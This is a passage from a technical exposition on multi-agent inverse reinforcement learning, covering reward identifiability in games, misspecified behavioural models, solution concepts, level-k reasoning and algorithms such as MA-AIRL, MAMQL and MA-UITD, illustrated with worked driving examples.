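For multi-step games, Freihaut and Ramponi give conditions under which two observations should identify a separable reward. In one case, the transitions change but B keeps the same policy, as when a town alters its roads but the other drivers keep their habits. The part of the reward that depends on B then averages to the same amount in both environments and cancels, so the single-agent rank test applies. If the test is passed, the observations identify U plus the average of W, up to a constant, but not how much each of B's actions matters to A. This case is also unusual, since B would normally adapt to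 the new transitions.

In the other case, the two opponents have different policies, and the unknowns are the two value functions and the values of W. The appendix requires a matrix with |S|(|B| + 1) columns to have rank |S|(|B| + 1) − 1. That rank would leave only a constant unidentified, but the matrix can never reach it. (The main text requires a rank larger than the number of columns.)

Suppose other drivers go 20% of the time in one town and 40% in another. Give driver A an extra reward of 2 whenever the other driver yields and −3 whenever the other driver goes. In the first town, this adds 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 on average at every step, whatever A does. In the second, it adds 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. A behaves the same in both towns with or without the extra reward, so we can't tell from any amount of data from them whether A has it. The extra reward would matter in a third town where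 drivers go 20% of the time at some junctions and 40% at others, because A would then prefer routes through the junctions where drivers yield more often.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, B's rewards are the negative of A's, so both players' choices carry information about the same numbers. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, combine this with the assumption that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features:

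R(a, b) = θ·φ(a, b)

Here φ(a, b) is a list of d features of the outcome, and θ contains their unknown weights. At a QRE, comparing each of A's other actions with one reference action gives |A| − 1 linear equations in θ, and doing the same for B gives |B| − 1 more. Liao and colleagues prove that θ is identifiable exactly when these |A| + |B| − 2 equations have rank d. If each player has five actions, there are eight equations, so at most eight weights are identifiable.

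Suppose a getaway car can take the north or the south road, and a police car can block one of them. If the police guess wrong, the getaway car earns v for escaping north and w for escaping south. If they guess right, it earns nothing. With λ = 1, recordings show that the getaway car goes north 51.1% of the time and the police block the north road 73.9% of the time. The two players' choices give

0.261v − 0.739w = log(0.511 / 0.489) = 0.044

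0.511v − 0.489w = log(0.739 / 0.261) = 1.041

so v is about 3 and w about 1. The getaway car uses both roads almost equally, and someone who watched only that car might think that they were equally valuable. The police car's behaviour shows that they are not.

If the police had goals of their own, such as keeping traffic moving on the north road, we could no longer draw definite conclusions about the getaway car's rewards from their choices. The car's one equation would not be enough to determine both v and w.

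Liao and colleagues first estimate both players' policies from real recordings, then choose the weights θ that come closest to satisfying all the equations. When the rank is too low, they estimate the whole set of weights that fit. They also extend the method to zero-sum Markov games, and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) extends the method to cases where the noise level is unknown.

The applications that Liao and colleagues mention often fall outside these assumptions. In one, firms set prices in response to each other, but two firms can both gain by raising their prices. In another, one operator in a freight network minimises costs and the other maximises its profit from traffic, and these goals need not be exact opposites.

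### Which games qualify

No one appears to have surveyed how often real general-sum games meet these conditions. The examples so far suggest that it is uncommon:

| Game | A's reward ignores B's action | Separable | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | No | No | No |
| Two cooks with individual rewards | No | No | No |
| First-price auction | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a fixed cost and benefit | No | Yes | No |
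| Getaway car and police | No | No | Yes |
| Junction with arrivals and collisions in the state | Yes | Yes | No |

The junction qualifies because of how an engineer describes it, and other games with physical outcomes may allow a similar description. But the engineer has to know in advance that drivers care about collisions rather than, say, the other driver's rudeness. Even then, the rank test can fail if the recorded opponents behave too similarly.

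For games like Chicken, it is more practical to record the same agent with several clearly different partners. In a one-shot game, this requires only that the agent's rewards and noise level stay the same across partners, not that the rewards take a special form.

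## Wrong assumptions about how the demonstrators reason

The equations for noisy play give correct rewards only if the players are noisy in the way the equations assume. Every IRL method has a similar weakness, because it relies on a *behavioural model*, a rule f that turns any reward into a policy. If the demonstrators turned their true reward R into behaviour by a different rule g, the algorithm looks for a learned reward R̂ that solves

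f(R̂) = g(R)

If some reward solves this equation, the fit is perfect, so nobody notices a problem, and the difference between f and g ends up in R̂.

### Errors a model can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determine which wrong assumptions about how a demonstrator chooses actions still lead to an acceptable reward, given one demonstrator and unlimited data. They consider a learned reward acceptable if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

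A model that assumes the demonstrator always acts optimally treats any mistake in the recordings as an optimal action.

The Boltzmann model is more robust, since it recovers the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a driver takes the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. With β = 1, the model assigns the best route a reward log(0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9 higher than the other two, which it rates as equal. If the best route closes, a car trained on this reward is as likely to take the route worth 0 as the one worth 9. The only error that preserves the whole ranking is a wrong value of β.

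Maximum causal entropy IRL also preserves the ranking only when the error is in the noise level. Even mistaking a maximum-entropy demonstrator for a Boltzmann one can produce a wrong ranking. Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann demonstrator values each action as if all later choices will be optimal, without the maximum-entropy bonus for future randomness. Suppose a left turn leads to one road worth 10, and a right turn leads to a choice of three roads worth 9.5 each. With γ = 0.9, the bonus makes the maximum-entropy driver turn right 63% of the time. An engineer who assumes the Boltzmann model wrongly concludes that turning right is better.

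### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Recall the driver at the fork, who has γ = 0.9 and turns left 86% of the time because the bridge is worth 2 more than the tunnel. An engineer who assumes γ = 0.89 needs a reward that satisfies

[R(left) − R(right)] + 0.89 [R(bridge) − R(tunnel)] = 1.8

One solution makes turning left better by 891.8 and the bridge worse by 1,000. With the correct discount factor, the left side becomes 891.8 − 900 = −8.2, so a car trained on this reward takes the tunnel. (If the engineer also trains the car with γ = 0.89, the two mistakes cancel and it takes the bridge.)

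A sensible algorithm would avoid such huge rewards. It might set the difference between the turns to zero and the bridge's advantage to 2.02, which is nearly right. Good results are therefore still possible, but the theorem shows that they can't be guaranteed.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the size of the error using a distance between two rewards, which is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Under the standard models, even a tiny mistake in the discount factor or the transitions means there is no guarantee that the distance is below 0.5. Two rewards at a distance of 0.5 point 60 degrees apart when standardised and treated as vectors.

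Small errors in the observed policy can be worse still. If a driver turns left 51% of the time and the engineer estimates 49%, the learned preference is reversed, and the learned reward is at a distance of 1 from the true one. But this distance ignores the size of rewards, so a mistake about a driver who barely cares counts as much as one about a driver who cares a great deal.

Restricting the possible rewards can also help, for example when an engineer knows that arriving is the only event with a reward. Skalse and Abate note that the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. If there is also a collision penalty, the discount factor matters again, because a driver weighs a possible crash now against arriving later.

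In a game, a driver's expectations about the other agents' actions determine the induced decision process the driver is trying to solve, so an engineer who misjudges those expectations uses the wrong dynamics.

### Choosing a solution concept

For several agents, the behavioural model must include a *solution concept*, a rule for which joint policies count as the outcome of a game. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, argue that the engineer must know this concept in advance, because the players' actions do not reveal it. They develop inference methods for five:

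- *Cooperative*: the players maximise the sum of their rewards.
- *Nash*: they play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward.
- *Correlated*: they play the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying.
- *Adversarial*: they play a Nash equilibrium in which neither player would be hurt if the other changed action.
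- *Coordination*: they play a Nash equilibrium that gives each player their highest possible reward.

Suppose the recordings from Chicken always show car A yielding and car B going. Each concept leads to different conclusions about the rewards:

| Assumed concept | What the recordings imply | Do the true rewards fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | No other outcome has a higher total | Yes |
| Nash | Neither car gains by changing alone, and no other Nash equilibrium has a higher total | Yes |
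| Correlated | Neither car gains by changing alone, and no correlated equilibrium has a higher total | Yes |
| Adversarial | Neither car gains by changing alone, A would do no worse if B yielded, and B would do no worse if A went | No |
| Coordination | Both cars like this outcome best | No |

An engineer who assumed an adversarial equilibrium would conclude that B likes a crash at least as much as crossing alone. If the engineer instead assumed a coordination equilibrium, they would conclude that A likes no outcome more than waiting for B.

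An engineer can mistake a sacrifice for a preference. Suppose two cooks want to deliver as many soups as possible between them, so A cooks and B passes ingredients, even though B gives up a reward of 10 by not cooking. An engineer who assumes the cooks are playing a Nash equilibrium will conclude that B does at least as well by passing as by cooking, and so infer that B gets some reward from passing ingredients.

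Even the correct solution concept may allow more than one outcome. In Chicken, three of the four outcomes tie for the highest total payoff, and two of those are Nash equilibria, yet Lin and colleagues state that the cooperative, Nash and correlated solutions are unique in every game.

Lin and colleagues tested how assuming the wrong solution concept affects the inferred rewards, using two small grids where two agents walk home. They computed the agents' policies under four of the concepts, then inferred the rewards with the method that assumes the same concept, with single-agent IRL, and with an earlier method that assumes an ordinary Nash equilibrium. On the first grid, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the errors for cooperative agents were 0.0015 with the matching method, 0.061 with single-agent IRL and 0.104 with the Nash method. For agents at a coordination equilibrium, the errors were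 0.026, 0.409 and 0.085, in the same order.

The equilibrium concept explains only part of the difference, since the methods also choose differently among the rewards that fit. Even when the agents were at a Nash equilibrium, the earlier method had an error of 0.104, while the matching method had none.

Background knowledge mattered at least as much in a simulated soccer game, where Lin and colleagues correctly assumed an adversarial equilibrium. They trained one player on the learned reward and an opponent on the true one. The first player won none of 5,000 games and lost 32% when the reward was learned from vague initial assumptions about the rewards, but won 25% and lost 25% when those assumptions were detailed.

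Real players may not share a solution concept, or even agree on what game they are playing. *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026) considers players who each compute an equilibrium of the game they think they are playing. If they have different games in mind, their joint action need not be an equilibrium, even if each calculates perfectly.

### How far ahead people reason

An equilibrium player expects the others to respond to its strategy, knows that they expect the same of it, and so on without end. *Level-k* models limit this reasoning to a few steps. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and a level-2 player responds to level-1 players. In the *quantal* version, the responses are noisy, as in a Boltzmann policy.

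The choice of level-0 rule can reverse what level-1 and level-2 drivers do in Chicken, even when all the drivers have the same rewards. If level-0 drivers decide by a coin toss, going earns a level-1 driver −4.5 on average and yielding earns −0.5, so level 1 yields, and level 2, expecting this, goes. If level-0 drivers always yield, level 1 goes and level 2 yields.

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, simulated two agents leaving a room by different doors. Their level-0 agents tended to accommodate others, so level-1 agents were aggressive and level-2 agents cautious. In their examples, two level-1 agents collided, two level-2 agents wasted time, and a mixed pair left quickly and safely. From 100 such demonstrations, the researchers inferred the rewards and levels together. They identified the two agents' levels correctly 86% and 92% of the time. Their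 learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a method that assumed each agent knew the other's path in advance. The comparison favored their method because the demonstrators followed the same model it assumed.

No model matches human behavior exactly. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) used recordings of real drivers at a forced merge, where one car must enter a lane that another car occupies. They trained on 30 interactions and tested on 15 others. They modeled each driver's reward as a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety. The algorithm alternated between estimating each driver's intelligence level from their actions and adjusting the weights to make the recordings more likely.

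They compared this with two simpler assumptions: that every driver reasons one step ahead, and that each driver follows the other's known path. They simulated the test merges using each method's learned rewards and model of how drivers interact.

| Assumption | Average distance from the real paths | Correct decisions on whether to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Levels vary between drivers | 10.86 | 93% |
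| Everyone reasons one step ahead | 17.38 | 73% |
| Each driver follows the other's known path | 24.02 | 60% |

If each test merge counts as one decision, these percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct out of 15, so the lead over the one-step model is only three merges.

The same recordings also produced different rewards under different assumptions. When reasoning levels could vary, the merging driver balanced all three features, and the driver with right of way put more weight on progress and comfort. When everyone was assumed to reason one step ahead, both drivers appeared to care mainly about safety and comfort. Under the known-path assumption, the weights of the driver with right of way depended on where the algorithm started, with some runs emphasising safety and others progress.

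Tian and colleagues find their own weights plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to others. But nobody knows these drivers' true rewards. The test shows that the learned rewards and the model of reasoning work well together, but both could still be wrong if their errors compensate for each other.

### Dislike of conflict or a false belief

Suppose other drivers in a town go 5% of the time, and driver A goes 27% of the time. As before, g is what A gains by going when the other driver yields, and l is what A loses by going when the other driver goes. If A is a Boltzmann player with β = 1 who believes that others go with probability q, then

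(1 − q)g − ql = log(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1

Two explanations fit equally well:

- A knows that q is 0.05 and especially dislikes conflict, with g = 1 and l = 39.
- A has the ordinary Chicken rewards, g = 1 and l = 9, but wrongly believes that q is 0.2.

An engineer who assumes A's beliefs are accurate learns l = 39. A car trained on that reward yields to anyone who goes more than 2.5% of the time, so in this town it always yields. If A in fact had a false belief, going would have earned 0.5 more per encounter than yielding under A's true rewards. If the engineer assumes A had a false belief but A in fact dislikes conflict, the car always goes and loses 1 per encounter.

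The previous section's remedy, watching A with different partners, can make things worse. Suppose A believes that 20% of drivers go wherever A happens to be, and the engineer also records A in a town where this is true. A again goes 27% of the time. The engineer, still assuming accurate beliefs, solves

0.95g − 0.05l = −1

0.80g − 0.20l = −1

and gets g = −1 and l = 1. Apparently A dislikes going by the same amount whatever the other driver does. There is only one solution, so nothing warns the engineer that it is wrong.

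A could correct this belief by counting how often others go. Other false beliefs are harder to correct. If A believes that other drivers speed up whenever A starts to move, A may always wait and never learn that this is false. Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which everyone's beliefs fit what they see but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.

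Players can also be cautious because they know their beliefs may be wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) models players who treat their beliefs about others as approximations and guard against errors in them. For example, A might think that between 5% and 20% of drivers go, and plan for 20%. People may also distort probabilities they know. In the room simulations, Tian and colleagues found that such distortions made level-1 agents more cautious and level-2 agents more aggressive.

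An engineer could separate the explanations by telling A the true figure. If A believes it and had only been mistaken, A should start going 62% of the time, whereas the rate should stay at 27% if A dislikes conflict. Asking A to estimate how often others go would also help.

A self-driving car could also run small experiments. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) describes a car that actively learns how deeply nearby drivers reason and how closely they follow their best option. If such a car stopped early and obviously, and A still hesitated, it would be less plausible that A was hesitating because of a false belief about whether the car would go.

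### Noise level and reward scale

The example above assumes β = 1, but we cannot use the recordings to separate β from the size of the rewards, because a Boltzmann policy depends only on β times the reward. A driver with β = 1, g = 1 and l = 9 behaves exactly like one with β = 0.1, g = 10 and l = 90.

For a single agent this is harmless, since multiplying all rewards by 10 does not change which policies are better. It matters once an engineer combines the learned reward with other rewards or penalties. A hand-written penalty of 2 for rolling through a stop sign outweighs a gain of 1 from going but not a gain of 10. Similarly, when several people's rewards are added up, the person whose rewards have the largest scale counts the most.

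*Blind Inverse Game Theory* settles the scale for zero-sum games by assuming that the engineer knows the overall size of the reward weights. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate both players' policies from how often they take each action.
2. Solve the equilibrium equations by least squares, as if the noise level λ = 1/β were 1. This gives the weights divided by the true λ.
3. Rescale the weights to the assumed size C. The rescaling factor is the estimate of λ.

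For the getaway car and the police, step 2 gives values of 3 for the north road and 1 for the south, so the weights have a size of √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16. If C is 1, the values become 0.95 and 0.32, and λ is 0.32. The solution is unique exactly when the equations have full rank and the players do not choose uniformly at random.

In random games with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 observations, the true λ was 2 and the true weights had size 1. The average errors in the weights were:

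| Treatment of λ | Error |
|---|---|
| Estimated, with the size of the weights known | 0.124 |
| Fixed at the true value, 2 | 0.140 |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.503 |
| Fixed at 4 | 1.045 |

The two large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Halving λ halves the learned weights, which gives an error of 0.5, and doubling it doubles them, which gives an error of 1. The blind method avoids this because it is given the correct size of the weights, so it requires prior knowledge of that size instead of λ. When the assumed size was wrong by a factor of up to 10, the estimate of λ was wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features remained accurate.

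The method also works in simulated zero-sum Markov games, even when it has to estimate the transitions. But it assumes both players are equally noisy. If the getaway driver were five times as noisy as the police, the same recordings would imply that the north road was worth about four times as much as the south, instead of three times.

### What remains unknown about people

An engineer studying people in a general-sum game may have to infer their rewards, beliefs, depth of reasoning and noise all at once. No one appears to have shown when this is possible. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that, even for one person, a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both the reward and the behavioural model from a single data set. For example, a driver who always takes the bridge might like the bridge and plan well, or hate it and plan as badly as possible.

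Much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium, which *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* treats as the standard assumption for inverse games. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover wrong behavioural models, but only for one agent and in the worst case. They do not show how large the error would be for typical people, or for people who do not discount with a fixed γ.

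A more convincing test would measure people's beliefs independently, for example by asking drivers what they expect the other car to do, and then check whether the learned rewards predict their behaviour with new partners. It would also need to track changes in their reasoning. Tian and colleagues assume that each driver's reasoning level stays fixed during a merge, but they noticed drivers briefly competing for dominance at the start. Demonstrators who are still learning may change even more from one recording to the next.

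## Learning while the other agents change

Suppose cars A and B meet 100 times at the intersection from the Chicken example. For the first 50 meetings, B always yields and A always goes. B then starts going half the time. A goes ten more times, crashes five times, and yields from then on.

A's rewards never change. Throughout, going is the better action for A only when its partner goes less than 10% of the time. An engineer who looked only at A's choices would conclude that A used to like going and then stopped.

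An engineer who pooled all 100 meetings and assumed a Nash equilibrium would make a different mistake, underestimating A's loss from going when B goes (l) relative to its gain from going when B yields (g). A went in 60% of the meetings and B in 25%. Since A used both actions, the equilibrium assumption implies that A was indifferent between them, so 0.75g = 0.25l, or l = 3g. The true figure is l = 9g. A car trained on the inferred rewards would go against a partner who goes 20% of the time, and would lose an average of 1 per meeting by doing so.

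Other agents can change at three different stages:

- *Adapting demonstrators* are still learning while someone records them, like A and B here.
- *Co-learners* are the policies that an inference algorithm trains side by side. Each update to one of them changes the problem that the others face.
- *New partners* are the agents that a finished policy meets later, such as the strangers that car B crashed into when it used its learned reward from Chicken.

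Most algorithms for multi-agent IRL deal with co-learners. They can do this well and still misread adapting demonstrators.

### Why co-learners are a problem

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that when other agents update their policies, an agent's expected return can change even if its own policy and the environment stay the same. The usual convergence guarantees for single-agent reinforcement learning then no longer apply.

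Suppose an algorithm judges a candidate reward for A by training a car on it and comparing that car with the recordings. If the trained car drives badly, the reward may be wrong, or the algorithm may not yet imitate B well. IESAR, the method behind the learned game of Chicken, avoids this problem by estimating B's policy from the recordings and keeping it fixed. The next two methods train all the agents together.

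### MA-AIRL

MA-AIRL, the method of *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, models how rewards lead to joint behaviour with the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. This equilibrium is defined by a hypothetical process in which the agents take turns revising their actions. Each agent treats the others' current actions as fixed and picks a new action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its reward), so a larger λ makes it choose high-reward actions more consistently. After many turns, the frequencies of the joint actions settle down, and these frequencies are the equilibrium. In a multi-step game, the procedure uses Q-values instead of rewards and works backwards from the last step.

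When the cars revise their choices in Chicken with λ = 1, exactly one car goes in 84% of cases and both yield in nearly all the rest. They crash about once in 19,000 meetings. At the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) where each car goes 22% of the time, they crash in 5% of meetings. The revising cars crash less often because each responds to the other's current action rather than to its average behaviour.

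The probability of a joint action has no convenient formula in this model. MA-AIRL therefore uses the *pseudolikelihood*, which is the product of the probabilities of each agent's action given the others' actions. If the demonstrations come from such an equilibrium and there are enough of them, maximising the pseudolikelihood gives the same rewards as maximising the true likelihood.

The algorithm approximates this with a contest. Each agent i has an imitating policy qᵢ and a *discriminator*, a classifier that tries to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the imitator's:

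Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)), where fᵢ = R̂ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)

R̂ᵢ is the learned reward, and the potential Φᵢ is meant to absorb any shaping. In each round, the algorithm runs the current imitators in the environment, adjusts every fᵢ so that the discriminators classify better, and then trains each imitator to maximise fᵢ − log qᵢ. The pseudolikelihood theorem concerns the best-fitting rewards and does not guarantee that this training procedure finds them.

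When the imitators match the demonstrators perfectly, the discriminator cannot tell them apart, so Dᵢ = 1/2 and fᵢ must equal log πᴱᵢ(aᵢ | s), the log-probability of the demonstrator's action. In one-shot Chicken, at the QRE where both cars go 22% of the time, A's learned reward for going, relative to yielding, is therefore its log odds of going, −1.24, whatever the other car does. At the QRE where A goes 73% of the time because B almost never does, it is +0.98. A's true rewards are the same in both cases, but MA-AIRL would learn a reward that favors yielding in the first case and going in the second.

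Multi-step games are a less extreme case, because the state can include the other cars' positions and speeds. The learned reward can then depend on those cars indirectly.

### MAMQL

Haynam and colleagues replace the contest with a version of IQ-Learn. Their method, MAMQL, learns a *marginalised critic* for each agent: an estimate Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) of the long-run value of the agent's own action, averaged over what the others may do. This is the same Q̄ᵢ that appears in the QRE formula, so it gives the agent's Boltzmann policy directly. With λ = 1, the critic also gives the averaged reward:

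R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γ E[Vᵢ(s′)], where Vᵢ(s) = log Σ exp(Q̄ᵢ(s, a′))

The expectation is over the others' actions and the next state. This is the *soft Bellman condition*, and it is IQ-Learn's formula for the reward applied to the agent's induced decision process. The critic loss is therefore IQ-Learn's objective with the sign reversed:

(1 − γ) E₀[Vᵢ(s₀)] − Eᴰ[φ(R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ))], with φ(x) = x − x²/4

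Haynam and colleagues got better results when they replaced the first term with an average of Vᵢ(s) − γVᵢ(s′) over new runs of the current policies.

A separate step then looks for a reward Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) that does depend on the others' actions. MAMQL trains a network so that its rewards, averaged over the partners' current policies, match R̄ᵢ. In principle this separates what A wants from what B happens to be doing, which MA-AIRL's learned reward cannot do in one-shot Chicken. But there is only one equation for each of A's actions. At the 22% equilibrium, going earns A −1.46 on average, so the network needs

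0.776x + 0.224y = −1.46

where x is the reward for going when B yields and y the reward for a crash. The true values are 1 and −10. MAMQL also penalises some rewards to choose among the solutions. If the penalty is on squared rewards, the result is x = −1.74 and y = −0.50, so the learned driver minds a crash less than a clear road.

### The one-sample shortcut in MAMQL

Computing E[Vᵢ(s′)] exactly would require averaging over every combination of actions the partners might take. MAMQL instead uses Vᵢ(s′) for the single next state in the recording. This estimate is biased because the recorded next state depends on what the demonstrators' partners did, while the expectation is over what the learned partners would do. Haynam and colleagues argue that the two should be similar once the learned partners perform well enough.

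Early in training, the imitators do not behave like the recorded agents. Suppose the next state is worth 2 to A if it crosses safely and −4 if B also goes. If the recorded B goes 5% of the time, the next state is worth 1.7 on average. If the untrained imitator of B still goes half the time, the correct average is −1. With γ = 0.9, the estimate of A's averaged reward for going is too low by 0.9 × 2.7 ≈ 2.4. One advantage of the shortcut here is that it gives the critic a steadier target, because the recorded states stay the same while the imitators change.

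More training does not help if the demonstrators coordinated through something missing from the state. Suppose a traffic light let A go in half the recordings and B in the other half, but the engineer left the light out of the data. Each imitator learns to go half the time, as its demonstrator did. Whenever A went in the recordings, B yielded, so the estimated value of the next state is 2. But two imitators who choose independently crash in half the cases where A goes, so the correct value is −1. Adding the light to the state would solve this.

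A subtler error remains even when the imitators are perfect. Because φ squares the estimate, random variation in the next state's value lowers the average of φ by γ²/4 times the variance. When B goes 5% of the time, the variance is 1.71 and the average falls by about 0.35. The algorithm can avoid this reduction by giving crashes and safe crossings more similar values, which is the opposite of what an engineer wants. The same thing happens in single-agent problems when the environment is random, but in a game, variation in a partner's choices is enough to cause it.

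### MA-UITD

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring the rewards of interacting animals. Nobody has a reliable simulator for these animals, so the method uses only recordings of them and trains no co-learners.

MA-UITD assumes that each agent's reward is a weighted sum of features of the next state, wᵢ·Φ(s′). All agents share the features Φ, which the method learns, but each agent has its own weights wᵢ. The *successor features* of an action are the expected discounted totals of each feature after an agent takes it. MA-UITD averages these totals over what the agent believes the others will do, which gives the *belief-conditioned successor features*, Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ). The value of an action is then wᵢ·Ψ̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ).

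For example, suppose the features are arrivals and collisions, with weights 2 and −4. The following totals are made up:

| Partner | A's action | Arrivals | Collisions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Go | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.72 |
| Cautious | Wait | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Aggressive | Go | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Aggressive | Wait | 0.75 | 0.01 | 1.46 |

A should go if the partner is cautious and wait if the partner is aggressive. The partner's behavior changes only the totals, not the weights, which express what A wants.

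Training alternates between two losses. One is *contrastive*: it asks that the recorded action score higher than several randomly drawn alternatives. This works for continuous actions such as steering, where an algorithm can't list every option. The other is a *temporal-difference* loss, which makes the totals consistent from one step to the next:

‖ Ψ̄ᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ) − [ Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γΨ̄ᵢ(sₜ₊₁, aᵢ,ₜ₊₁) ] ‖²

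The next state and the agent's next action both come from the recordings. Fitting many such steps averages over the partners' behaviour, so the method needs no model of the partners or the environment. But like MAMQL, it has difficulty with the missing traffic light, because the recordings contain no case where A and B both go.

The formulas allow any belief about the others, including those of a level-k reasoner. The training procedure, however, assumes that each agent's beliefs match what the others did in the recordings, so it can still infer a dislike of conflict when the agent instead held a false belief. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs and rewards jointly to future work. They also warn that rewards for states outside the recordings depend largely on the choice of model.

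Zhang and colleagues applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had come to lead and the other to follow. The learned reward rose sharply for followers when they were close to their partner, and much less for leaders. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that followers are motivated to stay close. But a follower might stay close only because the leader usually heads for a reward zone. If so, the learned reward describes a strategy, and it would wrongly predict that the mouse would also follow a leader that wandered at random.

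The table compares what the three methods rely on.

| Method | Source of the partners' behaviour | New runs needed | Assumption about the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | Imitators in training | Yes | They come from a unique equilibrium in which agents respond to each other's actual actions |
| MAMQL | Imitators in training, plus recorded next states | Yes, in the reported version | Each agent responds noisily to the others' average play |
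| MA-UITD | Recordings only | No | The joint policy stays the same and beliefs about it are accurate |

None of them allows for demonstrators like A and B at the start of this section, who changed their behaviour halfway through.

### An expert who responds to the learner

Sometimes the learner and the demonstrator are in the same game. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has to infer what a pedestrian wants while both cross the same intersection. If the vehicle becomes pushier, the pedestrian may hesitate more, so each change in the vehicle's policy also changes the demonstrations.

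Their algorithm uses two nested loops. At each step of the outer loop, the vehicle follows its current policy and records how the pedestrian responds. The inner loop adjusts the pedestrian's estimated reward to make the recorded responses more likely. The outer loop then changes the vehicle's policy to raise its own return. Mao and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of outer steps, for any relation between the two agents' rewards.

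The new recordings can also reduce ambiguity about the pedestrian's reward, since they show the pedestrian with a series of different partners. But the method assumes that the pedestrian's behaviour depends only on their reward and the vehicle's current policy. This assumption fails if the pedestrian also reacts to how aggressively the vehicle drove last week.

### What a learner would regret

When the demonstrators themselves are adapting, an engineer can replace equilibrium with a weaker assumption. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that each player does nearly as well over the whole record as it could have done by repeating any single action. With T rounds and payoffs Uᵢ, this means that for every fixed action a′,

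(1/T) Σ Uᵢ(aᵗ) ≥ (1/T) Σ Uᵢ(a′, aᵗ₋ᵢ) − ε

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the player's *regret*. Many learning algorithms achieve low regret over time, so the engineer does not need to know which one a player uses.

In the 100 meetings between A and B, A went 55 times when B yielded and 5 times when B also went. Compared with always yielding, A gained 55g − 5l. Always going would have gained 75g − 25l. If A has no regret, then

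55g − 5l ≥ 0 and 55g − 5l ≥ 75g − 25l

so l is between g and 11g. This range includes the true value of 9g, which the equilibrium assumption ruled out. The engineer did not even need to know when B changed.

The assumption can still fail. Suppose A had gone 20 more times instead of 10, hoping B would back down, and had crashed 10 times. The upper limit would then be 6g, which excludes the true value unless the engineer allows a regret of 0.3 per meeting. The calculation treats B's actions as fixed, so it does not account for A's attempt to influence B.

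Nekipelov and colleagues developed the method for search advertising, where advertisers bid for clicks and keep adjusting their bids. Suppose that a steady high bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks a day for an extra $20, and a steady low bid would have brought 30 fewer and saved $45. If the advertiser has no regret, they must value a click at $1 at most, or the high bid would have been better. They must also value it at $1.50 at least, or the low bid would have been better. No value meets both conditions. If the engineer allows a regret of up to $6 a day, only a value of $1.30 fits. If the engineer allows up to $12, any value from $1.10 to $1.60 fits.

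Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers in Microsoft's search auctions often bid as much as 40% below the estimated value of a click. Some of each advertiser's listings had almost no regret, as they would at an equilibrium. A large share had clearly positive regret, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them. The regret could also be due to changes in the value of a click, which the method assumes is fixed.

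Nobody knows these advertisers' true values, but experimenters can assign values to players in a laboratory. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) describes how to get a single estimate from the method by choosing the value with the least regret, which is $1.30 in the example. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) tested such estimates on an advertising auction and several two-player games with known values. Its own regret-based method was consistently more precise than both the least-regret estimate and methods that assume a Nash equilibrium.

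### Two policies in a row

An engineer who knows how the agents learn can infer much more. In *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi (2023) consider agents that learn in rounds. During a round, every agent keeps its policy fixed and estimates the value of its actions against the others. Then all the agents switch at the same time to Boltzmann policies based on those values.

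If πᵢ is an agent's old policy, πᵢ′ its new one and λ the noise level, its averaged reward is

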